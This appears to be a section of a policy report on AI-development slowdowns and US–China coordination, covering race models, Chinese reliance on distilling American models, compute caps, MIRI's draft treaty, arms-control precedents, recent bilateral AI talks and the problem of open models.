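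The full model produces four situations, according to a column in The New Indian Express. In "Safe Harmony" both sides pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard hurries to overtake it. The columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes Subversion, because it relies on export controls to hold China back. But he reports that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. Chips must still matter at some point, since a country with very few couldn't overtake even a rival that had stopped. But the result is a good reason to share evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing, a step Amodei's essay mentions only briefly.

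Political language can also make an agreement harder. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Leaders who believe this put W close to 1. Daley adds that if a large lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to accept even monitoring that only warns each side of what the other is doing.

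The model can't establish which situation the world is in, because its 15 percent risk of catastrophe is the median answer to a survey and nobody knows how leaders in Washington or Beijing would estimate C. The model also has only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a similar race, notes that companies and smaller states may be competing too.

### What would an American slowdown do to Chinese AI?

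According to ChinaTalk, China is less likely than many people fear to keep its present speed and overtake a slower United States, because Chinese developers owe much of their speed to American ones.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch measures from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how far behind China would be without American work to follow. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and IFP estimates from past trends that this should give them a lead of around 13 months. That is consistent with the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, at which a 16-fold advantage is worth just over 12 months.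 Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP also estimated that training on American models' outputs recovers about six and a half months of the gap.

ChinaTalk suspects the true benefit is larger, and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. A Chinese company can wait a few months and buy the same training environments much more cheaply. It can also benefit from stolen secrets or copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, though it would have less to copy if those companies slowed down.

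ChinaTalk concludes from this that limits on compute or AI-driven research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. How much the lead would shrink depends on the limit and how long it lasts. The table gives two rough estimates of how long China would take to catch up if its companies kept improving at the pace of the American frontier before the slowdown. The first starts from the present gap of seven months. The second starts from 13 months, which assumes that Chinese companies lost everything they gain from drafting.

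| Limit in the United States | American pace, compared with no limit | Catch-up from 7 months behind | Catch-up from 13 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training compute | 41% | 1 year | Nearly 2 years |
| Compute may double each year | 66% | Under 2 years | Just over 3 years |
| 90-day waiting period, at today's research speed-up | 87% | 4½ years | Over 8 years |

The true figure is probably between the two estimates, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned but find less and less that was new. A shortage of chips could slow them further. If these figures are right, the United States could adopt a waiting period without China's agreement and keep most of its lead for years. It could maintain a fixed cap for a year or perhaps two.

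Delaying the release of finished models is different from slowing AI development, and it may not reduce American companies' lead over Chinese companies at all. If American companies hold a model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies wait six months longer to learn from it.

The main counterargument is that Chinese researchers can build strong models with less compute. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points to DeepSeek's R1, which outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the compute, and argues that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can test more ideas, and that American companies also adopt efficient Chinese methods. That is a fair reply about who leads, but it doesn't dispute that China will eventually have very powerful AI.

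American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its coding skills, because customers can still see the commands it runs and the code it writes. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding skills the most. In one campaign that Anthropic disclosed in September, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. AI-driven AI research requires these same skills.

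### MIRI's draft agreement

A slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would need China's consent. Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and puts his speed limit on recursive self-improvement at the third level.

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an agreement at the top of this scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

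| Part of the agreement | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China start an executive council, which can admit others. The coalition aims to include every country, and a technical body coordinates inspections. |
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free. |
| Chips | Members find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. |
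| Research | No work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. |
| Enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary the disruption of forbidden projects. |

The training ceiling is strict. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't at the frontier even in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed secure ways for chips to report their own use. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and could do about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. Its owner could break the approval rule unnoticed, but would need about five years to reach the training ceiling.

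Better methods would gradually weaken the compute ceiling, so the draft would also ban some work on algorithms. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can think about algorithms without a large data centre.

The draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that hesitate to join, with economic sanctions if those incentives fail. Disrupting a forbidden project is much more dangerous. Sanctions or sabotage might stop a small country but could start a war with a nuclear power. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other's main remedy would be to resume its own development.

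Some critics reject the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also find traditional arms control ill-suited to human-level AI. This objection is stronger against the research rules than against the compute ceiling, since inspectors can count chips. Amodei objects to any pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

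Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, and would impose costs on industry. They add that it might help authoritarian governments and that inspections could leak secrets. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, and they have written a version that governments could adopt in stages.

### What missiles and nuclear tests can teach

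The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's comparison with the SALT treaties is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can count missiles by satellite but can't measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then put several warheads on each missile. Developers under a compute cap could similarly get more capability out of each operation.

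The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to verify. Seismologists couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, while both countries went on testing underground.

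An AI treaty on this pattern would cap pretraining in large data centres and leave out reinforcement learning and AI-driven research. It would probably be much easier to negotiate than a complete one, but developers would move their effort to whatever it left out, as the nuclear powers did.

Daley points out that both numbers of inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of scientific calculation. He thinks better technology may not settle such disputes over AI, because the tools that expose a forbidden training run can also reveal military secrets. A government that fears spying then restricts access, so its rival becomes less certain and demands more.

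A ban without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, much as a data centre that serves customers can also be used for research.

Daley suggests starting with a weaker bargain, in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. This wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would reduce the fear of a surprise. Governments could also test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this before the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but that would be far too long for AI.

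### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to slow it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

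The first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, China and the US agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

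The Trump administration still says publicly that America must win the AI race. The White House accord that Trump signed with six companies does not limit what they train. China says it wants cooperation on AI governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. NIPP (2026) sees the proposed organization as an attempt to build a rival to the Western safety institutes. China's state media have attacked Amodei's proposal as a way of keeping China behind.

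That suspicion has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against distillation. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* mentioned American–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

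*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development and use that threat to obtain limits that bind both countries. This would give Beijing a reason to sign, but the United States must also be willing to lift some restrictions in return. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whatever China agrees to, which leaves the United States much less to offer.

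Other proposals are more modest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on automated AI research and to prepare ways to verify them. The Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the September talks but urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. These steps wouldn't restrain anyone yet, but they could shorten negotiations if a serious incident changed either government's mind.

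### Developers outside any agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If the two countries slowed down instead of stopping, catching up would take longer because they would still be advancing. Developers outside the agreement would also need chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply.

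Smaller countries may object to a limit they had no part in writing. The New Indian Express notes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also hurt India, which the newspaper ranks third in AI. MIRI's draft lets the council admit other countries, but the first two members would write the rules.

In the United States, companies that reject a limit can try to stop it from becoming law. The New Indian Express reports that a proposed self-regulatory body for AI was dropped in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president. They argued that the body would entrench the three leading developers. If such companies stayed out of a voluntary agreement, its members would lose customers to them and have a good excuse to leave.

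Open models are a harder problem because anyone can download their parameters. A regulator can fine the company that published a model but can't recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can train it further, and this may need little hardware because the pretraining is already done. By the earlier arithmetic, 29 H100s could add 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 100 days. A compute cap that counts all of a model's past training would forbid this if the published model was already at the ceiling, but inspectors would have to find the 29 chips to enforce it.

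A waiting period fails in a different way, because rivals outside the agreement don't have to wait. If a developer published a new model on the first day of its own 90-day wait, those rivals could use it for AI research before the developer could. A law could ban publication until the wait was over, but it wouldn't apply to a company in another country. The limits could still work if open models stayed well behind the frontier, as DeepSeek-R1 now does. But if an outsider published one that matched the best permitted models, companies under the limits would have to hold off on research that anyone else could do.
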